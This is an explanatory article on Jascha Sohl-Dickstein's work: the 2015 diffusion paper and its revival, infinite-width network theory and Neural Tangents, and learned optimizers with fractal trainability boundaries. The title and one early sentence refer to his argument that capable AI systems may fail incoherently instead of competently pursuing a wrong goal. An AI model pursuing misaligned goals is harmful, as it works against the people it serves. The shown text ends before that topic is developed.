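# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein: diffusion models, wide neural networks, learned optimizers and the hot mess theory of AI misalignment

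## His career and the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. His best-known work is a 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning it makes new examples that resemble its training data. In training, it learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

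He trained in computational neuroscience, and much of his work uses ideas from physics. At Google his group studied what happens to neural networks as they become infinitely wide, and trained neural networks to train other neural networks. Since 2023 he has argued that more capable AI systems tend to fail incoherently instead of competently pursuing a wrong goal.

All of this work builds on neural networks trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it.

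### From Berkeley to Anthropic

Sohl-Dickstein "worked on Mars" before graduate school, according to a biography posted in 2023 by ICLR, a machine learning conference. He received his PhD in 2012 from the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked in Bruno Olshausen's lab at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. He wrote on his web page from those years that most of his projects were about handling probability models that are "highly flexible but intractable", using ideas from statistical mechanics and dynamical systems theory. The 2015 diffusion paper addresses the same problem.

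By August 2012 he was a postdoc in Surya Ganguli's lab at Stanford and was also working with Khan Academy, the online education non-profit. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015), the diffusion paper, dates from this period. Three of the four people who wrote it were at Stanford, and the fourth, Eric Weiss, was at Berkeley. Khan Academy and the US Office of Naval Research funded Sohl-Dickstein's work on it.

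He then joined Google Brain, where he became a senior staff research scientist and led a team with interests in machine learning, physics and neuroscience. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. He had moved to Anthropic by 15 August 2025, when the moderator of his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* introduced him as a research scientist there.

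### Flexible models and tractable ones

A probability model of images assigns a density to every possible image, high for plausible pictures and low for static. A Gaussian model is easy to fit to data, sample from and evaluate at any point, but it describes photographs very poorly. Other models can take almost any shape. Dividing any non-negative function φ(x) by a constant Z that makes the total probability one gives a valid distribution, p(x) = φ(x)/Z.

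Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The usual workaround is a long run of random sampling, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers had many approximations by 2015, but Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues judged that these reduced the tradeoff without removing it. They built their model from a long chain of small random steps, each simple enough to have a known probability, instead of describing the complicated distribution all at once.

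### Adding noise, and learning to take it away

The forward process turns data into noise by fixed rules. At each step it shrinks the current value slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here ε is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and βₜ, the diffusion rate, sets how much noise enters at step t. The shrinking keeps the values from spreading without limit, and data that start with variance 1 keep variance 1. The steps can also be combined into one. If ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, then xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, so a computer can calculate the data at any noise level directly from x₀.

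The list of β values is the noise schedule. For Gaussian noise, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues let training choose most of the schedule, though they noted that a fixed one seemed to work just as well. For their binary data version, which flips bits at random, they set βₜ = 1/(T − t + 1), where T is the total number of steps. This erases 1/T of the original signal at every step.

In a simple one-dimensional example, half the data points are +1, half are −1, and β stays at 0.2. The table follows the points that started at +1.

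| Steps taken | Average position (signal) | Standard deviation (noise) | Signal ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

After two steps, a point at 0.5 has a 90% chance of having started at +1. After ten steps, a point at 0.5 has only a 59% chance, and after twenty the chance is close to 50%. By then the two groups have merged into one Gaussian cloud, which is easy to sample from.

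To generate data, the model has to reverse this process, inferring from a point's present value where it was one step earlier. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of each possible earlier value by multiplying how common that value was by the chance that the forward step would take it to the present value. When β is small, that chance is a Gaussian function of the earlier value, so narrow that the log-density of the earlier values is almost a straight line across it. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its center but keeps its shape. The reverse step is therefore nearly Gaussian too, a result that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took from the mathematician William Feller's 1949 work. The center moves by roughly β times the slope of the log-density. This slope, called the score, gives the direction in which data become more probable.

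The toy case also shows why large steps fail. If the point at 0.5 after two steps started at +1, its position one step earlier was about 0.75 on average; if it started at −1, about −0.25. Each of these two distributions has a standard deviation of 0.33, so their centers are three standard deviations apart and no single Gaussian fits their blend. When the same noise level is reached in steps of β = 0.001, the centers are only a seventh of a standard deviation apart and the blend is very nearly Gaussian. Smaller steps mean more of them, and most of the image models in the paper used 1,000.

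The network only has to learn the mean and variance of each reverse step, which it predicts from a noisy value and the step number. In training, the original x₀ is known, so the exact distribution of the previous value is known too. Among many training examples that pass through 0.5 at step two, about nine in ten have a target of 0.75 and the rest have a target of −0.25. The network learns to predict the average, 0.65, which is the correct mean for the reverse step.

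The loss that makes this happen is a variational bound, a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability the model gives to the data. Training pushes it up. Apart from entropy terms that do not involve the network, the bound is a sum with one term per step:

− Σₜ KL( q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here q is the true distribution of the previous value and p is the network's estimate of it. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Training the network therefore means solving a thousand ordinary regression problems instead of computing an intractable sum over all images.

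The 2015 paper's method for estimating probabilities comes from physics. Calculating the probability of a particular image directly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the paths from noise that end there, and nearly all paths end somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead ran paths forward from the image and averaged the ratio of reverse to forward probabilities. They took this from the Jarzynski equality of 1997, a result in nonequilibrium thermodynamics that statisticians use under the name annealed importance sampling. Annealed importance sampling uses a chain of gradually changing distributions to help estimate something about a separately defined model, whereas the 2015 paper uses the chain itself as the model. If the chain's forward and reverse paths match exactly, the bound becomes an equality. Such a chain is the counterpart of a quasi-static process in thermodynamics,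 which is so slow that it can run backwards without loss.

The paper also showed how to combine a trained model with outside information by slightly changing each reverse step, with no retraining. The group used this method to fill in a missing patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph of tree bark, and cracks in the bark continued plausibly into the new region. Later work used the method extensively.

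### What the experiments found

The first tests used toy datasets. On the "swiss roll", a spiral of points in two dimensions, a network with 16 hidden units learned the shape using 40 diffusion steps. The bound was 2.35 bits, 6.45 bits better than a plain Gaussian. On binary sequences with a 1 in every fifth place, the model scored −2.414 bits per sequence, compared with −2.322 for a perfect model.

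For images, the cleanest win was on "dead leaves", synthetic pictures of overlapping circles that share many statistics with natural scenes. The diffusion model scored 1.489 bits per pixel, against 1.244 for the previous best method, with higher being better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it came second:

| Model on MNIST | Estimated log-likelihood (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 174 |
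| Deep belief network | 199 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 309 |
| Diffusion model | 317 |
| Adversarial network | 325 |
| Training data itself, as a ceiling | 349 |

The MNIST numbers come from an indirect estimate based on samples, which the group used because earlier papers had, so a gap of 8 bits should not carry much weight. The bound was −0.55 bits per pixel for bark textures and 5.4 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. These were gains of 1.5 and 11.5, respectively, over a plain Gaussian. There was no competing model to compare with on either dataset. An earlier version of the paper reported a higher CIFAR-10 figure, which the group withdrew after finding that the model had partly learned the rounding of pixel values. The 5.4 is also not comparable with the "bits per dimension" in later papers, where lower is better.

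Overall this was a respectable showing for a new method. It was not a reason for anyone to drop what they were using.

### Five quiet years, and what ended them

People were using, or about to use, generative adversarial networks (GANs), which appeared in 2014 and train an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. GANs were hard to train and could get stuck producing only part of the range of the data, but their images looked better than those of early diffusion models and took only a single pass to generate. Sohl-Dickstein recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) that a viewer had to squint at his early samples to decide that a "colored blob looks like a truck". Sampling was also far too slow, and he did not think that people at the time found the work exciting.

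The revival started from a different idea. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained a network to estimate the score directly. In a procedure called Langevin dynamics, a sampler can then start anywhere and move towards more probable images, with some random noise added at each step. This works badly on clean data, because real images occupy such a small part of the space of all possible images that the score is undefined almost everywhere, and the network has no training examples from the empty regions where sampling begins. Even with exact scores, plain Langevin sampling got the proportions wrong in a toy test with a fifth of the data in one cluster and the rest in another. Song and Ermon therefore added noise to the data at many strengths, trained one network on all of them, and sampled from the noisiest level down. This is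 very close to the 2015 method, which Yang Song had never heard of. He told Quanta Magazine that Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after publication to point out the connection.

Two measures used in these papers rely on a standard image classifier. The Inception score rises when the classifier recognizes clear and varied objects in the generated images. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Song and Ermon reached an Inception score of 8.87 on CIFAR-10, a record for models trained without class labels, and an FID of 25.32.

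A year later, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reached an FID of 3.17. It kept the 2015 framework but trained the network to take a noisy image and predict the noise that was added to it. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over steps, without the weights that the variational bound would put on each step. Dropping the weights shifts the emphasis of training from nearly clean images, where the task is easy, to heavily noisy ones. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, up to a known scale factor, so this change connected the 2015 paper to Song and Ermon's.

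Ho and colleagues ran comparisons that help to separate the effect of the new loss from that of five years of better networks. When they trained their modern network with something close to the 2015 objective (predict the mean, learn the variance, train on the full bound), the FID was 23.69. Fixing the variance lowered it to 13.22, and predicting the noise with the simplified loss lowered it to 3.17. So a modern network with roughly the old objective would have done about as well as Song and Ermon's model, and the rest of the improvement came from the new objective. The new model beat GANs only narrowly on FID. The best GAN in the comparison that also worked without class labels had an FID of 3.26 and a higher Inception score, 9.74 against 9.46. Sampling still took 1,000 passes through the network.

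Sohl-Dickstein himself helped to write the paper that joined the two lines. Song did part of the work as an intern at Google Brain, and the result was Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. It lets the number of steps go to infinity, so that noise enters continuously. The forward process becomes a stochastic differential equation, a rule for motion with a steady drift f and a random part of strength g:

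dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where dw is an infinitesimal bit of random noise. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 gives the equation for the same process in reverse:

dx = [ f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(x) ] dt + g(t) dw̄

where time now runs backwards and dw̄ is the matching noise. The only unknown is ∇ log pₜ(x), the score of the data at noise level t. Song and Ermon's method and Ho's turn out to be two choices of f and g, chopped into finite steps.

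Any numerical solver for such equations could now generate images. Song and colleagues also derived an equation with no randomness that produces the same distribution, which makes it possible to compute exact likelihoods and generate images in fewer steps. They generalized the bark trick so that one model trained without labels could fill in missing regions, color black-and-white pictures or produce a requested class. With larger networks, they reached an FID of 2.20 and an Inception score of 9.89 on CIFAR-10, ahead of the GAN on both, and made the first 1,024-by-1,024 images from a model of this type.

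### Who deserves the credit

The ICLR biography describes Sohl-Dickstein as "most (in)famous for inventing diffusion models". That seems right for the framework. *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023), a technical overview, credits the 2015 paper with first proposing to destroy structure in data gradually and build a generative model by learning the reversal. The framework's parts were older. Feller and Anderson had worked out the mathematics of reversal, Jarzynski and the statistician Radford Neal had used the gradual chain, and a 2006 paper by Cristian Sminchisescu and colleagues contained a similar variational bound. Denoising autoencoders, networks that clean up corrupted inputs, had also existed for years, though they usually handled noise of only one strength.

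Histories of the field differ on the turning point. Blopig's *A timeline of sampling methods of diffusion models* starts the modern era with Ho and colleagues. Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Diffusion models*, dates the theory to the 1980s and some of the ideas to at least 2015, and credits the 2020 paper on differential equations with popularizing them.

High image quality came with later models. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality samples, which was a fair description of the 2015 results. Song and Ermon's work also suggests that the field would have arrived at something like diffusion without the 2015 paper, perhaps with little delay. But Ho's model builds directly on the 2015 one, including its forward process and bound, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen all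 used some variation of Ho's model.

### What diffusion is used for now

Diffusion models spread from images to other uses. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, protein and material design, weather forecasting and fast approximate solutions to the equations of physics. Blopig traces essentially every choice in a modern diffusion model for protein design to a handful of papers, including Ho's and the differential equation paper.

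Text is the newest application of diffusion models. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, so text diffusion models typically blank out tokens and learn to restore them, many at once. The 2015 paper's bit-flipping model was an early example of diffusion on discrete data. Ho and colleagues noticed in 2020 that diffusion and autoregression are related. If the forward process blanks out one position per step in a fixed order, the reverse process is an autoregressive model.

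The attraction of diffusion for generating text is speed, although people once ignored the method partly because it was slow. An autoregressive model needs one pass per token, while a diffusion model can revise a whole passage in each pass. Stefano Ermon, Song's co-author from 2019, now runs Inception, which sells diffusion language models. Menlo Ventures, which led Inception's funding round in November 2025, reports in *From the Lab to the Frontier* that the company's reasoning model, Mercury 2, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on standard chips. In *Diffusion LLM & Why the Future of AI Won't Be Autoregressive*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Ermon argued that diffusion may overtake the autoregressive approach in language as well, though it had not done so by then.

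## Infinitely wide networks and the Neural Tangents library

At Google Brain, Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues studied neural networks with infinitely many units in each layer. There is a formula for what such a network will compute after training, whereas no useful formula exists for an ordinary network with millions of weights.

Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyze because of averaging. One roll of a die is unpredictable, but the average of a million rolls is almost certain to fall within 0.01 of 3.5. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each unit's output is random too. But an average over all the units in a layer gets closer to a fixed value as the layer's width (its number of units) grows. At infinite width the average equals that value, so theorists can use it in calculations.

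### Random networks as Gaussian processes

In 1994, Radford Neal, whose work on gradual chains also influenced the diffusion paper, analyzed infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. The network's output is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to the width, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. The outputs for any set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, so the network defines a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The process is completely determined by its mean, which is zero here, and its kernel. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together across random draws of the weights.

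Neal suggested that deeper networks might behave the same way. Jaehoon Lee, Yasaman Bahri, Roman Novak, Samuel Schoenholz, Jeffrey Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Lee and Bahri led the work. At about the same time, Matthews, Hron and colleagues showed the same in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), with all the layers widening together.

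The kernel of a deep network comes from a calculation that runs layer by layer:

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · (x · x′) / d

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[ φ(z) · φ(z′) ]

Here d is the number of values in an input, and σ_w² sets the variance of the weights. Each unit also adds a random bias with variance σ_b². The nonlinearity φ turns a unit's summed input into its response. z and z′ are one unit's summed inputs when the network receives x and x′. They are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by the previous layer's kernel, and E is the average over them. Each new value of the kernel therefore depends on only three numbers from the previous layer, not on the individual weights.

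For the common ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, the average has an exact formula. With σ_w² = 2 and no bias, each input keeps its overall size and only the correlation c between two inputs changes:

c_next = [ √(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c ] / π

Two unrelated inputs start at c = 0, and after one layer c is 1/π, or about 0.32. The table shows how c changes over the layers for this pair and for a pair that starts out similar.

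| Layers | Unrelated pair | Similar pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce overlapping patterns, and the overlap grows with depth. After ten layers, the kernel barely distinguishes the unrelated pair from the similar one.

This matters because the Gaussian process's predictions depend on the inputs only through the kernel. For training inputs X with targets Y, the average prediction at a new input x* is K(x*, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y, with a small correction if the targets are noisy. If there is a single training example with target 1, an input that has a correlation of 0.60 with it gets a prediction of 0.60 and a variance of 0.64. With ten layers, a completely unrelated input would get a prediction of 0.87.

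Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with those of ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the best ReLU kernel reached 55.7% accuracy and the best trained ReLU network reached 53.1%. With 50,000 MNIST training digits, the accuracies were 98.8% and 98.6%. Trained networks came closer to the kernel's results as they got wider. The process also gives an uncertainty for every prediction, and more uncertain predictions tended to have larger errors.

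### Order and chaos

The same recursion had come up a year earlier, in a study of how signals travel through untrained networks. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, a group that included Sohl-Dickstein and his former supervisor Surya Ganguli, followed two nearby inputs through many random layers. The key quantity is

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[ φ′(√q* · z)² ]

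where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, q* is the size at which signals settle, and z is a standard Gaussian. On average, each layer multiplies a small squared difference between two inputs by χ₁. Below 1, the network is in an ordered phase and nearby inputs merge. Above 1, it is in a chaotic phase and they fly apart. In the chaotic phase, a simple curve of inputs becomes so tangled that its curvature grows exponentially with depth.

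*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer, Ganguli and Sohl-Dickstein, 2016) connected this to training. As gradients travel backwards through the network, each layer multiplies their squared size by χ₁, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. In the ordered phase, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value over a depth scale of ξ = −1/ln χ₁ layers. The group trained networks of 10 to 300 layers and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers when χ₁ is 0.9 and about 600 when it is 0.99. They did not know why the number was six. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, removes the sharp boundary between the two phases, and switching off just 1% of units limited trainable networks to about 100 layers.

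Their theory did not cover ReLU, but ReLU's squared slope averages one half, so the table's weight variance of 2 gives χ₁ = 1 exactly. The example is therefore on the boundary, where the correlations approach 1 slowly. Lee and colleagues later found that Gaussian process predictions were also most accurate near the boundary.

### What training does

So far no network has learned anything by gradient descent. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied that part of the theory, independently of the Google group. They defined a second kernel:

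Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ( ∂f(x)/∂θₚ ) · ( ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ )

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights and biases θₚ. The tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on one example moves the output for another. In an ordinary network it depends on the random starting weights and changes as they change. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it takes a fixed value and stays there throughout training. It has its own recursion, Θˡ = Kˡ + Θˡ⁻¹ · K̇ˡ, where K̇ˡ is σ_w² times the average of φ′(z) · φ′(z′). The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training the layers below.

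Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what this means for the weights. As a network gets wider, each weight has to move less, because many tiny movements add up to a useful change in the output. Over such short distances the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights, so the whole network trains like a linear model. With squared loss, the error on the training set at time t is

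f_t(X) − Y = e^(−ηΘt) · ( f₀(X) − Y )

where η is the learning rate and Θ is the table of tangent kernel values for all pairs of training inputs.

In the earlier example, the tangent kernel after three hidden layers is 4 between an input and itself and about 1.06 between the two unrelated inputs. The part of the error that the two inputs share decays exponentially at a rate of 4 + 1.06, and the part that differs between them decays at a rate of 4 − 1.06. When the shared part is down to 1%, about 7% of the difference remains. For the pair that started with a correlation of 0.9, the off-diagonal value is about 2.99, and half of the difference remains when the shared part reaches 1%. A very wide network therefore first learns what similar inputs have in common, and learns to tell them apart only slowly. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network starts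 to fit noise.

Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between a network and its linear version shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, if the learning rate stays below a critical value. In their experiments, a modified wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, closely followed its linear version.

The kernel K describes Bayesian inference, which in effect averages the predictions of all random networks that fit the training data, without using gradient descent. The kernel Θ describes training a single random network by gradient descent. If only the last layer is trained, the two approaches give the same distribution of predictions. If every layer is trained, the predictions of networks with different random starts still form a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the Bayesian posterior for any probability model.

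### Neural Tangents

Using this theory meant deriving a new kernel by hand for each type of network, which could take an experienced researcher weeks or months. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Tangents*, automated the job. The team also included Jiri Hron, Lee, Alexander Alemi, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz. A user of their Python library describes a network as a list of layers:

`init_fn, apply_fn, kernel_fn = stax.serial(stax.Dense(2048), stax.Relu(), stax.Dense(10))`

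The first two functions create and run an ordinary network with 2,048 hidden units. The third computes K and Θ for the infinitely wide version, where the 2,048 has no effect. It uses a rule for each type of layer to convert an operation on units into an operation on kernels. From the kernels, the library calculates the infinite network's predictions after Bayesian inference or any amount of gradient descent. If a network's kernels have no exact formula, the library can estimate them by averaging over many random finite networks.

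The drawback is that the method scales poorly to large datasets. The kernel needs an entry for every pair of examples, and the time to solve the resulting equations grows with the cube of the number of examples. Going from 10,000 images to 50,000 means 25 times as many entries and 125 times as much work to solve. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, can make the kernel itself much slower to compute. If such a network averages over positions at the end, the calculation has to compare every pixel of each image with every pixel of every other image. The full CIFAR-10 kernel took about 1,200 GPU hours to compute, while solving the equations for 45,000 images took less than three minutes.

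### Finite against infinite

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz, Pennington, Ben Adlam, Lechao Xiao, Novak and Sohl-Dickstein used the library to make a careful comparison of finite and infinitely wide networks. They tested a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and two convolutional networks, each with eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional network flattened its final image into a list, and the other averaged over positions. The group first trained the finite networks with a small learning rate and no extras, to match the theory as closely as possible. They then added common training techniques, singly and in combination.

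| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite, plain training | 47.8 | 56.7 | 80.3 |
| Infinite, tangent kernel | 58.1 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| Infinite, Gaussian process | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Finite, augmented data and tuning | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Gaussian process, augmented data and preprocessing | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |

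With plain training, the infinite version was more accurate in two of the three designs. Much of the finite networks' shortfall came from random variation between runs. Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks raised their accuracy to about 58%, which matched the kernels. The Gaussian process usually outperformed the tangent kernel, although many people had assumed the reverse, and it needed about half the memory and computation.

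The last two rows are less favorable to the theory. Augmentation adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. With augmentation and good tuning, finite networks beat the kernels in every design, by more than 12 points in the flattened one. Large learning rates and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, improved finite networks but stopped them from matching the kernels, so the theory was most accurate for networks trained in a way that few practitioners would choose.

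### The missing features

Critics had already offered an explanation. Hidden units in a successful image network come to respond to useful features, such as edges or faces. In the infinite limit, each unit's response barely changes from its random starting point, so the network learns only how to combine the features it began with. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this lazy training. They showed that almost any model with adjustable parameters can be made to train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, so the effect is not special to neural networks. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, made a similar objection to the Bayesian version, whose kernel is fixed before any data arrive.

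The flattened convolutional network is an example of the problem. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, which should help the network recognize an object that has moved. At infinite width, sharing the filter provably has no effect on this network's output. Lee and colleagues found that finite networks benefited from sharing only when they were far from the kernel regime.

Whether an infinitely wide network can learn features depends on how it scales with width. Suppose a layer of n units feeds an output that divides their sum by √n. If n is 10,000, shifting every unit by 0.01 in the helpful direction changes the output by about 1, so the units hardly need to move. If the output divides by n instead, every unit has to shift by about 1. Theorists first studied the second choice in networks with one hidden layer, but in deep networks its standard form makes signals or gradients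 vanish. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, found a scaling of initial weights and learning rates that lets features develop at any depth. They used mathematical tools that Greg Yang had built mainly to extend the Gaussian process and tangent kernel results to more architectures. The drawback is that the kernel now changes during training, so the simple exponential formula no longer applies.

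In 2019, Lee and colleagues answered the criticism that wide networks train lazily by citing the close match between theory and experiment in practical networks. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the linear regime, though some layers might be far from it. In 2020 the group still considered wide networks the most promising route to a theory of deep learning, because nothing else described large networks exactly. This is a fair defense of the theory as a starting point, but the group's own accuracy figures make it harder to defend as an explanation of why the best networks work so well.

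### Where the theory stands

By 2026 the objection had become the textbook view. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) teaches the tangent kernel as a classic but says of its fixed features, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the framework elegant but conceptually limited. Some researchers still defend fixed features for particular tasks, as the title of *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

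Researchers still compute the tangent kernel for finite networks to study transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is adapted to another, and to search for good architectures. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) applies the infinite-width version to neural fields, networks that each store one image or scene, and proposes a learned feature map to make up for the kernel's weakness.

The most practical work to build on this research may be Yang and Hu's scaling, which lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a much wider one. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) extends this line of work to very deep networks and cites the edge-of-chaos papers as predecessors.

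Google no longer maintains the Neural Tangents library. The last version on Google's *Releases* page, 0.6.5, is a maintenance release, and the code last changed on 1 March 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. By May 2025 Google had archived the repository, so people can still read and copy the code, but the repository is closed to changes.

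## Neural networks that train other neural networks

The theory of infinitely wide networks describes training by plain gradient descent. In practice, most people use a more elaborate, hand-designed update rule, usually Adam. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues at Google tried to replace such rules with a learned optimizer, a small neural network that has learned how to train others.

### From Adam to a learned rule

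For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. Apart from two small corrections, the rule is:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w ← w − α · m / √v

Dividing by √v keeps the steps roughly the size of the learning rate, α, whether the gradients are large or small. The user still has to choose α, and usually needs several attempts to find a good value.

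A learned optimizer can keep the same averages, but a network U with its own weights θ replaces the last line:

w ← w − U(g, m, v, loss, fraction of training completed; θ)

The same U updates every weight, so it can train models of any size. In the inner loop, U trains a model for a number of steps. In the outer loop, called meta-training, a second algorithm adjusts θ to lower the meta-loss, a measure of how well the inner loop went. The meta-loss is usually the model's average loss during the run or its loss at the end. Meta-training takes a lot of compute because the outer loop needs many thousands of inner runs.

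Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used an LSTM, a network with a memory, as the optimizer. They meta-trained it on 100-step runs of a small network learning MNIST digits, and it beat Adam and other standard methods on that task. It still worked when they doubled the number of hidden units or the number of steps, but it failed when they changed the small network's nonlinearity to ReLU.

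Sohl-Dickstein's first paper on learned optimizers, *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017), tried to make them more general. The team meta-trained their optimizer on toy mathematical functions, none of which were neural networks. The optimizer used a tiny network for each weight, a larger one for each weight matrix and another for the whole model, with inputs modeled on Adam's averages. It trained two large image classifiers about as well as tuned standard optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress.

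### Exploding gradients and a fractal boundary

The obvious way to improve θ is to differentiate the meta-loss through the whole training run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, showed why this fails, using an optimizer whose only adjustable number θ is the learning rate. The derivative of the final loss contains products of the form

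(1 − θH₁) · (1 − θH₂) · … · (1 − θH_T)

where H is the curvature of the loss at each step. If each factor is 1.1, a hundred of them multiply to about 14,000, and a thousand to about 10⁴¹.

The meta-loss also becomes jagged. In one test, Metz and colleagues minimized the function (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6. Their optimizer used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. It settled in the shallow minimum with little momentum and reached the deep one with more. With still more, it swung back and forth before settling in one of the two. After a long run, a tiny change in momentum could therefore move the final loss from 0 to about −3.1.

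*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps this kind of irregularity. Sohl-Dickstein repeatedly trained a network with 16 hidden units from the same starting weights on the same data, changing only the learning rates of its two layers. Each pixel in his images is one training run, blue if it converged and red if it diverged. He made series of about 50 images, with nearly 17 million pixels per image and twice the magnification at each step. The boundary between converging and diverging runs kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale. This happened in all six setups he tried, including one with random batches of data, where he had expected the noise to blur the pattern.

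A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a curve so crinkled that it fills an area has a dimension of 2. The boundaries he found had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up that reports fractal-like boundaries in the type of transformer used for language models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal boundaries without neural networks, by adding cosine ripples to very simple loss functions.

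This matters for meta-training because the best settings usually lie close to the edge of instability, so a search for them heads towards the most irregular region. But Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom in, and he pointed out that parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the last layer trains, and its behavior has a simple exact formula.

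### Why short runs mislead

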